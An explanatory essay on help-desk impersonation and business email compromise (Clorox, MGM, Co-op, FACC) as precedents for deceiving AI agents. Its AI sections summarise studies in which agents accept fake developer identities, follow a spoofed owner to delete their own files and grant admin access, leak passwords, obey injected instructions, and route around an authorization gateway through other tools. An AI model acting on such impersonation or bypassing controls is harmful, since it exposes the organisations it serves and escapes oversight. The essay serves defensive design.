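# Help-desk impersonation and business email compromise as precedents for the impersonation of people to AI agents

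## The two frauds and the question they raise for AI agents

In help-desk impersonation and business email compromise, a criminal pretends to be someone an organization trusts in order to gain access to its systems or money. A help-desk impostor usually phones the help desk and claims to be an employee who cannot log in. Business email compromise starts with an email that seems to come from an executive, a colleague or a supplier and asks for a payment or a document. Either fraud can succeed without a software flaw if the story convinces someone who has the power to grant the request.

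Companies now give some of that power to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send mail, reset accounts or prepare payments. An impostor's message may therefore reach a program instead of a clerk. Organizations built their defenses against these frauds around human staff. Some of those defenses implicitly depend on a person sensing that something is wrong, and the practical problem is to identify which ones.

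### Pretexting by phone and by email

Both frauds are forms of pretexting, which means using an invented identity and story to get someone to disclose information or take an action. *What is pretexting?* (Holdsworth and Kosinski) describes the pretext as the way a con artist wins the victim's confidence. The story matters as much as the name, because a name alone gives the listener no reason to act. A caller who claims to have lost a phone and to be facing a deadline gives the listener a reason, along with an excuse for any missing proof.

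Pretexting by voice call is one kind of vishing, short for "voice phishing". (Phishing is the wider practice of sending deceptive messages to obtain logins, money or information.) Someone who receives a suspicious email can reread it or show it to a colleague, but checking is much harder during a phone call. Kosinski points out in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that the caller can keep adding demands and urgency, and that nobody else can step in.

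The usual target of such calls is the help desk, the staff or system that restores access for users who are locked out, for example by resetting passwords. It became a target partly because logins got harder to steal. Many organizations now require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a device. *Multifactor Authentication*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that a thief who has one credential still cannot meet the other requirement. But people lose phones, so somebody must be able to attach a new phone to an old account. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory on a criminal group, describes callers who posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset a password and move the employee's MFA to a device the callers controlled. The criminal then has both proofs, and the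 login page accepts them. The casino company MGM Resorts, attacked in 2023, is the best-known victim of this kind of call.

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which an email that appears to come from an executive, colleague or supplier causes a payment or disclosure. In examples from an archived FBI page, *Business email compromise*, a regular vendor sends an invoice with an updated address, or a chief executive asks an assistant to buy gift cards and send the serial numbers. Despite the name, the criminal doesn't need to break into anyone's mailbox. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* describes senders who imitate a real company's email domain and borrow display names. According to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, criminals typically use the authority of the person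 they impersonate to make the target act quickly or secretly. Victims reported about $3 billion in BEC losses for 2025 to IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint center.

BEC is hard to defend against because the victim is doing an ordinary part of the job. Accounts staff pay invoices all day, and suppliers do sometimes change their bank details.

### Who is asking, and what they may have

Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorization means establishing whether that person is allowed to have it carried out. Suppose an employee phones the help desk and asks for a colleague's password because the colleague is on holiday and a file is urgent. The help desk calls her back on the number in the staff directory and confirms that she is who she says she is. This authenticates her, but the help desk should still refuse because she is not authorized to have her colleague's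 password.

The two frauds exploit the opposite gap. A finance director is allowed to order a payment, and an employee is allowed to have a new phone attached to her own account. An impostor picks a request that the impersonated person would be entitled to make, so checking entitlement won't catch the fraud unless someone also checks that the requester is that person.

Login systems settle that point more narrowly than most users suppose. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as a process in which someone proves possession and control of authenticators (such as a password or a device) bound to an account. A successful login can show that the right phone is present, but someone must already have tied that phone to a person. When a user loses a phone, the help desk ties the new one to them. Because these callers have lost the usual proof, the help desk falls back on weaker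 kinds, such as knowledge-based authentication, which checks identity by asking for facts the real person should know.

Language models can also get either of these two questions wrong independently of the other. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The researchers then asked each model to test the claim by writing its own questions. Claude declined, saying it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama used knowledge-based authentication in its weakest form. Each wrote a quiz, graded it without an answer key and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers came from documented or public information and general engineering knowledge.

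Yet when Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral what the new status unlocked, both answered that it unlocked nothing. Authentication had failed, but judging by the models' own accounts of their permissions, authorization had not. Those accounts are limited evidence, because the researchers observed no tool use. If an application had stored the word "Verified" and let other software rely on it, both protections would have failed. Abbas and Xu therefore recommend that identity come from a component outside the model, and that nothing in the dialogue be able to create or change it.

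### What reaches an AI agent

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that can make decisions and take action with limited human supervision. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) explains how an agent acts on a message. A user sends the message to the agent's host program, which forwards the conversation to a language model. The model turns text into action by producing a "tool call", a structured request such as "send this file to this address", which the host program carries out.

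Before that point, the model receives everything as text in one long input, including the email, the sender's display name, the company's rules and the contents of any attachment. Software around the model may have more information, such as which account posted a message or whether an email came from outside the company. The model gets this information only if someone has arranged to pass it on, and it must then be checked against a reliable record.

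*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when an agent skips that comparison. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email, files and accounts on the chat service Discord. One researcher, whose requests an agent had already refused, changed their display name to the name of the agent's owner. In the same channel, the agent checked the fixed user ID behind the name, found that it didn't match the owner's and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier exchange, and nothing made it check the user ID, which still didn't match. It accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

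Even a message from someone's genuine account may come from an impostor. In *Phishing the agent*, published by the identity company Okta, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested what happens when a criminal takes over the chat account someone uses to direct an agent. The criminal then controls the agent and everything it has permission to access.

Agents can also look for confirmation in the wrong place. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that a thief had seized the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to go along, but then sought reassurance from the Discord account that was supposedly stolen. If the story had been true, the thief would have given the same reassurance. The agents also rejected every alternative proof they were offered, so an owner who really had lost the accounts would have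 had no way to regain access, a dilemma that human help desks face every day.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that when several agents share a job, ordinary handoffs between them can keep a claim that someone authorized an action but drop the note that nobody had verified the claim. When the note was missing, models reviewing the request downstream approved risky actions much more often.

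### Agent phishing and prompt injection

In agent phishing, an impostor sends an agent a plausible request through a normal channel. The term appears in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis on its own tests. Agent phishing differs from prompt injection, in which an agent reads material such as a web page or document and follows instructions hidden in it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that these instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

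In agent phishing, an impostor makes the request. For example, a stranger might sign an email with the team leader's name and ask an agent for the customer list. In prompt injection, the request is genuine, but the material the agent reads contains a harmful instruction. For instance, the real team leader might ask the agent to summarize a supplier's PDF that has an instruction to forward the customer list buried in it.

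This is why the defenses differ. Kodathala built a gateway, a program on a separate machine, that approves a tool call only if the latest user message carries a valid cryptographic signature and that user is allowed to do what the call requests. A phisher without the team leader's key cannot produce the signature. A tool call triggered by the poisoned PDF passes the signature check, because the real team leader opened the file and the call runs under the team leader's authority. The remaining defense is to limit which files, recipients and web addresses that user's agent may access. A filter that looks for hidden commands may catch the line in the PDF, but a phisher's polite request for this week's customer list gives it little to detect.

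Researchers often treat impersonation and prompt injection separately for similar reasons. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), the simulated attackers impersonate people and invent urgency, and a combined condition adds instructions for the agent to ignore its safety rules. Booth and colleagues also list prompt injection separately from authentication and authorization.

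The boundary between prompt injection and agent phishing is not clean, though. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the umbrella term for tricking people into giving up information or access. Its example is an email written like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring, which asserts that the reader's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. In testing, it worked half the time with one user request. The email contains both planted instructions and a false claim of authority, and OpenAI found that filters usually miss such messages because catching them amounts to detecting a lie. Shapira and colleagues trace both injection and the display-name trick to one structural weakness, which is that a model takes in instructions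 and data as the same kind of input. They may be right about the cause, but the distinction still matters for choosing a defense, and decades of help-desk and payment fraud are a precedent for agent phishing in particular.

### Three questions to ask of a defense

OpenAI advises builders to ask what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position. Its example is a customer-support worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some of the lies to succeed, so software caps the refund whether or not the worker believes the customer.

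That suggests three questions for any defense:

1. What fact does it check?
2. Who or what enforces it?
3. Does it need someone to notice that something is wrong?

An enforced check is one that software or procedure applies regardless of what the person or agent handling the request believes. A judgment check works only if that person or agent notices something wrong and acts on it.

A woman comes to a hotel's front desk, tells the clerk she is the guest in room 412 and has left her key inside, and asks for a spare. The hotel might do any of the following.

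| Check | What fact does it check? | Who or what enforces it? | Must someone notice something wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks for surname and room number | She knows two facts about the guest | The clerk, by habit | No, but the clerk can skip it |
| A house rule requires photo ID that matches the register | She looks like the registered guest's ID | The clerk, under the rule | Yes, if the photo is of someone else |
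| The key machine makes no card until it scans an ID in the registered name | She has an ID in that name | Software | No |
| The clerk refuses because she seems evasive | No definite fact | The clerk | Yes |

The surname and room number fail on the first question because anyone who stood nearby at check-in may have heard both. The check would still be worthless if a machine required them every time. The house rule has a different weakness. If the clerk may waive it for a guest who comes up from the pool without papers, it becomes a judgment check for whoever has the most convincing story. The register is used to check authorization, which is separate from identity. A husband with a valid passport whose name is not on the booking is authenticated but not authorized.

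The hotel could also call the mobile number on the booking. This is out-of-band confirmation, which means confirming a request through a second channel that the requester did not choose. Or the hotel could have a second employee approve every spare key. That is dual control, a rule that one party prepares an action and a different party must approve it.

If an AI agent takes the clerk's place, the key machine works as before, but the clerk's unease is gone or survives only in how the model interprets the wording. A house rule written into the agent's instructions looks like procedure, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it. In Varonis' tests, an agent with written instructions to verify identities still sent out passwords. Kodathala tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios, and among those evaluated in full, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%. With the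 gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of them.

That result comes from the gateway's own designer, and in a separate banking test the gateway also blocked a legitimate first-time payment. The protection also depended on the agent having no way around the gateway. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in file and web tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway.

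## How a call to the help desk opens a company's network

A help-desk attack has five stages. The criminal collects facts about an employee, phones the help desk in that employee's name, gets past the identity check, has the password and MFA reset, and moves from that account to the system that controls all the other accounts. The calls are short and ordinary. Losses at the companies described here ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

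Investigators and reporters attribute most of these attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of young English-speaking criminals. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) summarizes a US indictment alleging that members carried out 120 network intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, pointed out in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that attackers don't say who they are. His company's security advisers identified the group by its pattern of attack, which other criminals can copy, so the attribution is uncertain.

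### What the caller brings to the call

The caller needs a real employee's name and enough detail to sound like that person. Much of this is public, because people list their employer, job title and colleagues on networking sites such as LinkedIn. Some of it is for sale. In the 2024 attack on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, the attackers started with employees' partial login details. A senior officer at the UK's National Crime Agency told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that these came from well-known criminal marketplaces and forums. A caller who already has part of a login needs only the rest from the help desk, and is more believable for knowing that part.

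The help desk doesn't see this research, but it can check beforehand which of its security questions a stranger could answer. A manager's name is often one click away from the employee's profile, and many companies build user names from initials and surnames.

A help-desk worker can judge a caller by voice, claimed name, time of day and sometimes a record of earlier calls. The TfL attack started on a Saturday evening. Graphic Online's *Teen hackers who live streamed cyber-attack on TfL jailed* reports that the criminals chose that time to lower the chance that staff would discover them. The National Crime Agency officer said it took them several attempts to get the two-factor login reset. Several failed attempts on one account are a warning only if the worker who takes the next call can see them. Otherwise the impostor can keep calling until one worker agrees. The AI agent that Shapira and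 colleagues fooled by opening a new channel had the same weakness.

### Five calls to Clorox's help desk

In July 2025, the American bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT services company it had paid for about a decade to run its help desk, over an August 2023 cyberattack. The complaint gives an unusually close view of such calls because it includes partial transcripts of recorded ones, but it is one party's account of a disputed case.

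Clorox's written procedure had three parts, which Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) sets out:

1. The worker directs anyone who wants a password reset to MyID, Clorox's own tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords.
2. If MyID is unavailable, the worker asks for the name of the employee's manager and the employee's MyID user name before resetting anything.
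3. After the reset, the worker sends confirmation emails to the employee and to the manager.

Cognizant's help-desk workers apparently knew about the new process. CPO Magazine reports that, according to Clorox, internal Cognizant notes from February 2023 marked them as "educated" on it.

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes a phone call made on 11 August 2023. The caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a company whose software manages logins. The help-desk worker asked the caller to connect to Clorox's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that staff use from outside the office. This was a good test, whether or not the worker meant it as one, because a stranger without a VPN login could not have connected. The caller said they had no VPN password either, and the worker reset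 both passwords. The caller then said that Microsoft multi-factor authentication (MFA) wasn't working, and the worker reset that too.

Information Age counts five calls that day. Put together with The Record's account, they went roughly like this:

| Call | What the caller obtained | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| First | New Okta and VPN passwords, and a reset of Microsoft MFA | First employee |
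| Second | Another reset of Microsoft MFA | First employee |
| Third | Another reset of the Okta login and, apparently in the same call, a new phone number for codes sent by text message | First employee |
| Fourth and fifth | Resets of Okta MFA and Microsoft MFA | Second employee, who worked in IT security |

Clorox alleges that nobody ever verified the caller's identity. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* quotes one exchange in which the caller says they cannot connect without a password and the worker offers to provide one.

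Each request was ordinary, since people forget passwords and MFA apps break. But by the end of the first call, the caller had no Okta password, no VPN password and no working second factor, and so had not proved their identity. The worker treated each obstacle that would have stopped an impostor as a fault and removed it. By the third call, the account's activity that day was also unusual. The change of phone number was perhaps the most serious request, because it would send future login codes to the criminal. The help desk could have checked it simply by sending a message to the old number.

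The written procedure might have stopped this unprepared caller. Its fallback questions offered little protection against a caller who had done some research, since they asked for a manager's name and a user name. (CPO Magazine describes the second item as a MyID number, which would be harder to guess.) The emails were better protection. An email to the manager would have reached someone the caller did not control, and could have raised the alarm sooner than the three hours Clorox says it took to discover the intrusion. But the procedure left it to the help-desk worker to send the emails, and Clorox says the worker never did.

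Staff completed the resets without asking the caller anything, so the software evidently did not require an answer before issuing a password. The procedure was only an instruction to staff, and it would still be only an instruction to an AI agent with the same job and reset tool.

Cognizant denies responsibility. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgment would need the full transcripts. The lawsuit is mainly about who should bear the loss. Clorox puts its damages at $380 million, of which about $50 million was spent on repairs and most of the rest came from products it could not ship.

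### Callers who could answer the questions

Attacks on two British retailers in April 2025 suggest that help desks need to do more than follow their own rules.

Norman told the parliamentary committee that intruders first got into Marks and Spencer's systems on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than simply turning up and asking for a password change. The entry also involved a third party. The company discovered the intrusion on the afternoon of 19 April and first heard directly from the attackers about a week after the break-in. Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

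Norman did not tell the committee which details the impostor had, who the third party was or exactly what the impostor obtained. He said that 50,000 people, including contractors, work on the company's systems, and that an attacker has to be lucky with only one of them. In an organization that size, whoever answers the phone will rarely recognize the caller's voice.

The Co-op, a member-owned food retailer and funeral business, gave a more exact account on the same day. Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the criminals impersonated a colleague and successfully answered "a number of security questions" to get that colleague's account reset.

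At the Co-op, the help-desk worker asked the identity-check questions and the impostor answered them correctly, so stricter discipline would not have helped. The answers showed only that the caller knew certain facts. To find out whether the caller was the employee, the help desk would have had to test something other than knowledge, for example by calling the employee on a number already on file.

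The Co-op's next layer of defense worked much better. The criminals began to misuse the account about an hour after the reset. Within minutes, security software detected the misuse, restricted the account and alerted the security team. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts as the intruders tried to use them, and had cut off remote access by Sunday. The following Thursday, the Co-op's defenses blocked software the criminals had left behind from connecting to a website they controlled. The company then rebuilt about 40 important machines. It says it stopped the criminals from deploying the ransomware, but the intruders copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and food ordering ran on backup procedures for about two weeks.

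The software reacted to what the account did after the reset, so it did not matter who had granted the reset or how convincing the caller had been. That protection would work the same way if an AI agent had taken the call.

### From one account to the identity provider

An ordinary employee's account gives access only to what that employee uses. To take over a company, the criminal needs control of the identity provider, the service that checks logins for many applications so that staff can sign in once and reach them all. Okta and Microsoft both sell this service. An administrator of the identity provider can reset any user's login and decide what each user can open.

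In 2023 Okta described how attackers took over administrator accounts at several of its customers. TechTarget reports that the attackers apparently either already had the passwords to powerful accounts or could manipulate how the company's own directory checked them. They still needed the second factor, so they phoned the help desk and asked it to reset MFA on accounts belonging to "super administrators", who have the highest level of control. They then used those accounts to reset other people's logins without going through the help desk, and to give some accounts more privileges. They also connected a second identity provider, which they ran themselves, and used it to enter applications as other users.

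At Clorox, the caller gained privileged access in two steps. The caller used the first employee's account to look around the network and identify the second employee, who had privileged access through a job in IT security, and then phoned the help desk again.

A request to reset a super administrator's MFA sounds the same as a request from a clerk in accounts, but the help desk can look up the account holder's role in the company directory before doing anything. It could refuse to handle super administrators' accounts by phone, or require someone else to approve the change. Having a separate team for technical staff is not enough, since it did not protect MGM Resorts.

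### MGM Resorts, September 2023

MGM, the largest casino owner on the Las Vegas Strip, has said fairly little about how the intruders got in. AlphV, the ransomware group that claimed the attack, has said much more, and its full statement appears in *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting* (Dissent, 2023). AlphV was trying to extort money from MGM at the time and had a strong motive to make the company look foolish, so it matters which facts come from AlphV and which come from MGM.

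Insurance Journal's *MGM Hackers Waited for Days Before Issuing Their Ransom Demands* (2023) gives MGM's estimate of when the hack began. MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) gives the date of the data theft, and the company's filing with the US financial regulator (MGM Resorts, 2023) gives the cost.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September, evening | The intrusion begins | MGM |
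| 8 September | The attackers are inside the network | AlphV |
| 10 September | MGM blocks access to its Okta system and takes other systems offline | AlphV for the date; MGM confirms that it shut systems down |
| 11 September | The attackers take customers' personal data | MGM |
| 11 September | The attackers launch ransomware against more than 100 of the machines that host MGM's virtual servers | AlphV |
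| 12 September | MGM announces a "cybersecurity issue" | MGM |
| About 29 September | MGM establishes that the intruders obtained customer data | MGM |
| 5 October | MGM estimates the cost at about $100 million | MGM |

MGM estimated that the attack reduced operating earnings at its Las Vegas Strip and regional properties by $100 million. It separately reported less than $10 million in one-time costs for consultants, lawyers and other advisers. Its hotels were 88% full that September, down from 93% a year earlier, partly because customers had trouble booking through its website and apps. The company expected insurance to cover the losses.

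The filing does not mention a phone call, but MGM's chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, confirmed at an industry conference on 10 October that the attack was "partially social engineering", Vixio reported. He also said, in remarks the Las Vegas Review-Journal published, that MGM had one call center for staff whose machines had broken and another for its technical crew, and that the attackers had deceived the second. This fits Okta's description, since technical staff are likely to hold administrator accounts.

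AlphV says it had super administrator privileges in MGM's Okta system and the equivalent in its Microsoft cloud. MGM has not published anything as detailed, but Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, confirmed that the attackers abused Okta's technology at both MGM and its rival Caesars, according to Computer Weekly's *Okta confirms link to cyber attacks on Las Vegas casinos*.

The best-known detail of the MGM attack, a ten-minute call to the help desk, has the weakest support. On 12 September vx-underground, an online archive of malicious software, posted that AlphV had found an employee on LinkedIn, phoned the help desk and needed only a ten-minute conversation. News outlets repeated the story, including Engadget, whose *Hackers claim it only took a 10-minute phone call to shut down* presented it as the group's own claim. Two days later AlphV denied having spoken to anyone about the attack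 before its statement. Dissent asked the group whether the LinkedIn story was true, got no reply and called it unconfirmed and possibly refuted. MGM's chief executive confirms that someone deceived a call center, but the details of the LinkedIn search and the ten-minute call come from an unknown person who claimed to speak for the attackers.

AlphV and MGM also disagree about who caused the disruption. AlphV says it launched ransomware only after MGM had started shutting down its own systems, a decision it calls hasty. MGM says the shutdown protected customers' bank and card details. Both accounts agree that MGM shut down its own systems, as Clorox, Marks and Spencer and TfL also did. When intruders may control the identity provider, a company can't easily tell which logins are genuine, so disconnecting everything may be the only safe response. This partly explains why deceiving one call-center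 worker can cost a company so much.

MGM paid no ransom. Caesars, attacked shortly before, reportedly paid $15 million. Claims Journal (2024) takes that figure from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Caesars did not comment on it. Caesars told the regulator that the attackers had targeted an "outsourced IT support vendor". Clorox had also outsourced its help desk. When a help desk is outsourced, the person who decides whether to believe the caller works for a different company from the employee being impersonated.

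### Prison sentences, and calls in the other direction

In July 2026 a London court sentenced two members of Scattered Spider, Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, to five and a half years each. Jubair's sentence was for the attack on Transport for London (TfL) alone, while Flowers's included ten months for intrusions into two American healthcare systems. They were 17 and 18 when they attacked TfL. According to court reporting, they began with a familiar method, persuading a help-desk worker by phone to reset the password of an employee they were impersonating. The judge said little about the call in the sentencing remarks, Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026). He or she said that a mixture of social engineering and sophisticated software gave the pair access to TfL's systems "at increasingly high levels" over four days, and that their main motive was "selfish bravado".

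The attack cost TfL £29 million, according to the National Crime Agency, and put 148 systems out of action. Afterwards, all 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person at a TfL office. This was slow and expensive, but it prevented an impostor from resetting an employee's password over the phone.

The agency says its action against the two men effectively halted the group's criminal activity, and cites Microsoft in support. Allison Nixon, a security analyst quoted by Graphic Online, expects the sentences to do little to deter other young offenders. Both could be right, because anyone with a phone can try the same method.

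Criminals also reverse the roles, calling employees and posing as the company's internal IT help desk. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) reports a wave of these calls described by the security company Arctic Wolf. The caller talks the employee through what sounds like a routine setup of MFA or of a passkey, a login method that replaces the password. Then the caller sends a link to a login page that looks like the company's own and often has the company's name in its address.

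The page sits between the employee and Microsoft's real login service. The criminals operate it by hand for each victim. As the employee types the password and approves the MFA request, the criminals pass both along to Microsoft. Microsoft sends back a session token, the data that keeps a user signed in, and the criminals keep it so they can use the account without logging in again. They search the company's shared files site by site, copy documents and email in bulk, and demand money. Arctic Wolf found hundreds of web addresses imitating real companies, mostly in the United States, and says the callers most often go after directors, vice presidents and other executives.

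When a caller poses as the help desk, the employee has to authenticate the caller, and few companies give staff a way to do that. The employee knows only that the caller sounds like IT and that the link has the right name in it. They could hang up and ring the help desk on its published number, but this depends on their doubting the call. Arctic Wolf recommends training, along with forms of MFA that a fake page cannot relay. Such MFA protects even an employee who believes the caller. Better checks at the help desk would not stop these calls, and neither would replacing its staff with an AI agent, because the criminal never contacts the help desk.

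## How an email posing as an executive or supplier moves money

An impostor who gets a help desk to reset a password still has to turn that access into money, usually through ransom or stolen data. In business email compromise, the impostor doesn't need that step, because he emails someone who can make payments and asks for one. The Austrian aircraft-parts maker FACC lost about €50 million this way and told investors that the crime had not affected its IT infrastructure (FACC, 2016).

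### Four versions of the email

The best-known version carries the chief executive's name and goes to someone in accounts. It gives a reason for an unusual payment, often a secret takeover, and the same reason explains why the employee must hurry and tell nobody. The crudest senders type the executive's name into the display-name field of a free email account. More careful ones forge the company's address, or register a lookalike domain. (The domain is the part of an address after the @ sign, and a lookalike may differ from the real one by a single hyphen.)

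In the supplier version, the email says that a supplier has changed banks and gives new account details. The invoice may be genuine, with the right amount and due date, so the customer expects to pay it. A press text from OLG Linz (2026), an Austrian appeal court, describes a customer that paid an invoice into a fraudulent Polish account. When the money did not arrive, the supplier asked for it again. Each company said the other's email system had been hacked. The court that first heard the case held both equally at fault and awarded the supplier half of what it had claimed.

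In the payroll version, a criminal poses as an employee and asks the payroll office to send the salary to a different account. The sums are smaller, but people often change banks, and the employee may notice nothing until payday. In April 2025 the FBI warned about criminals who imitate the self-service websites where employees manage their own records. With a stolen login to the real site, a criminal could change the bank details without contacting the payroll office.

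The fourth version comes from a mailbox that the criminal has taken over, for example with a stolen password, so the name, address and domain are all real. The criminal can read old correspondence, pick an invoice that is about to fall due, and reply within the existing conversation.

| Version | What is false | What a mail system can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's urgent request | The name, and sometimes the address or domain | A forged company domain; an executive's name on an outside address |
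| Supplier's new bank details | The account number, and usually the address or domain | A forged supplier domain; sometimes a lookalike, or a sender who has never written before |
| Payroll change | The employee's name and the account number | A forged company domain; a private address, though real employees use those too |
| Any of these from a hijacked mailbox | Only the intent, and any account number given | Nothing about the sender; perhaps an unusual login to the mailbox |

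### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Email's original design lets any server put any address on the "From" line. Three standards partly fix this, each relying on records that a domain's owner publishes and the receiving mail server looks up.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. However, it checks the address that servers use for returning undeliverable mail, which readers rarely see. A criminal can put their own domain there and the chief executive's address on the From line, and the message passes.
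- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a cryptographic signature that the sending server adds. A valid one proves that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signing domain can also differ from the one on the From line.
- **DMARC** ties both to the From line. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one the reader sees. The owner also publishes a preference for what should happen to messages that fail, such as rejecting them.

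The current standard, the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, leaves the final decision on whether to reject a message to the organization receiving it. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the IETF, which sets internet standards, published this version in May 2026. If a domain's owner asks for rejection and the receiver complies, DMARC is an enforced check and works well against exact forgeries of that domain.

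But a pass proves only that the message was sent from a server or signed with a key that the domain's owner authorized. A criminal who registers a lookalike domain is its owner and can publish a server list and a key for it, so messages from that domain pass. A message from a free email account with an executive's name as the display name also passes, because none of the three standards checks the display name.

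A message from a hijacked mailbox goes out through the company's own servers with the company's own digital signature. It passes all three authentication checks (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) because they verify the domain, which is genuine, and not the person using the mailbox.

A DMARC pass alone is therefore of little use to an AI agent that processes invoices. Software could compare the sender's domain with the one on file for that supplier and catch an extra hyphen that a clerk might miss. This check would stop email from a lookalike domain but not from a hijacked mailbox, so the new account number has to be confirmed by some means other than the email.

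### A fraudulent payment at FACC, stage by stage

FACC later sued its former chief executive over the loss. Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, described the fraud in detail in its ruling on the lawsuit, *TE OGH 2021/8/3 8ObA109/20t* (2021). The ruling omits the names, but Reuters identifies the company.

On 22 December 2015 a team leader in financial accounting received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive's address. The writer said the company was preparing a takeover, praised her discretion and put her in charge of the payments. The writer also told her to discuss the matter only by email, and not to phone the chief executive or speak to him in person. The email mentioned a professor, and a man using the professor's name phoned her the same day. After 92 emails, she had sent about €54 million to accounts the criminals named.

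| Stage | What could have stopped the payment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A call to the chief executive | The email forbade it, and she obeyed |
| Entry | The weekly payment run, which required an approved invoice or a matching order | She made these transfers outside the run, and no limit applied to a single transfer |
| Approval | A signed instruction, required for drawing on a credit line | The criminals sent one with the chief executive's signature, apparently copied from a published financial report |
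| Release | Two bank cards, which two people were supposed to hold | She held all the cards |
| Onward transfer | A freeze on the receiving accounts | Authorities froze about a fifth of the money |

Five weeks earlier, the IT department had told all staff to check whether a sender's name matched the address behind it. The team leader checked and found two other addresses behind the chief executive's. She had noticed the problem, as a judgment check requires, but the court found that the criminals themselves dispelled her doubts with skilful argument and an address that seemed to belong to Austria's financial regulator.

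The team leader's superior, FACC's finance chief, had responded better to earlier attempts. In September and October, she received four emails that falsely showed the chief executive's address and asked for transfers. She forwarded them to the real chief executive and to IT, which blocked the sender. The block could not stop emails from other addresses, and the December email went to someone two levels below her. Warning the accounts staff might not have helped, because the trial court could not establish that the team leader would have refused if her department had known what the earlier emails said.

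The failure at the release stage matters most for AI agents. Each transfer needed codes from two bank cards, each with its own PIN. The finance chief had ordered staff to store the codes separately and have two people use them. But the team leader kept every card, with the PINs written down, in a folder in her office drawers. The head of accounting knew this, but the three managing directors did not. The banking system required both cards but could not detect that one person was using them. A company that gives one AI agent the credentials both to prepare and to approve a payment would create the same weakness.

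The supreme court considered that internal controls alone cannot prevent this kind of fraud, because it works by persuading employees to get around them. That is true of rules an employee can choose to ignore, but it is less convincing about the two cards. If a colleague had held one of them, the criminals would have had to deceive that colleague too, or persuade the team leader to involve someone she had promised not to tell.

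She booked the payments to an account for unexplained items, which had to be at zero by the end of the month. The head of accounting found them when he closed the December books. By then the criminals had had time to move the money. A Hong Kong company received about €4 million of it, according to Reuters' *Chinese man arrested in Hong Kong over FACC cyber attack in Austria* (2016). Police arrested a man authorized to sign for that company on suspicion of money laundering.

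The owner of a receiving account may also be a victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* describes one such case. In March 2025, an older buyer in Missouri was completing a property purchase and received instructions, supposedly from the title company (the firm that handles the paperwork in an American property sale), to wire more than $1.3 million. The money went to the account of someone already caught in an overpayment scam, in which the victim receives money and must pass part of it on. The criminals told the account's owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The city's bank could recall the money only because the earlier fraud had alerted the receiving bank.

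FACC's own figures differ slightly from the court's. FACC's *Annual Financial Report 2015/16* puts the outflow at €52.8 million, of which €10.9 million was frozen in the receiving accounts and €41.9 million was lost. According to FACC's *Fake President Incident* (2025), the company recovered €10.8 million in March 2025, about nine years after Chinese authorities froze it.

FACC dismissed its finance chief in February 2016 and its chief executive, Walter Stephan, that May. The Local's *Austrian firm fires CEO after €50-million cyber scam* (2016) reports that the supervisory board accused Stephan of severely violating his duties. But the courts rejected the company's claim against him, partly because the finance chief had told him that two people handled every transfer and Stephan had no reason to doubt it.

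### Arup and the faked video call

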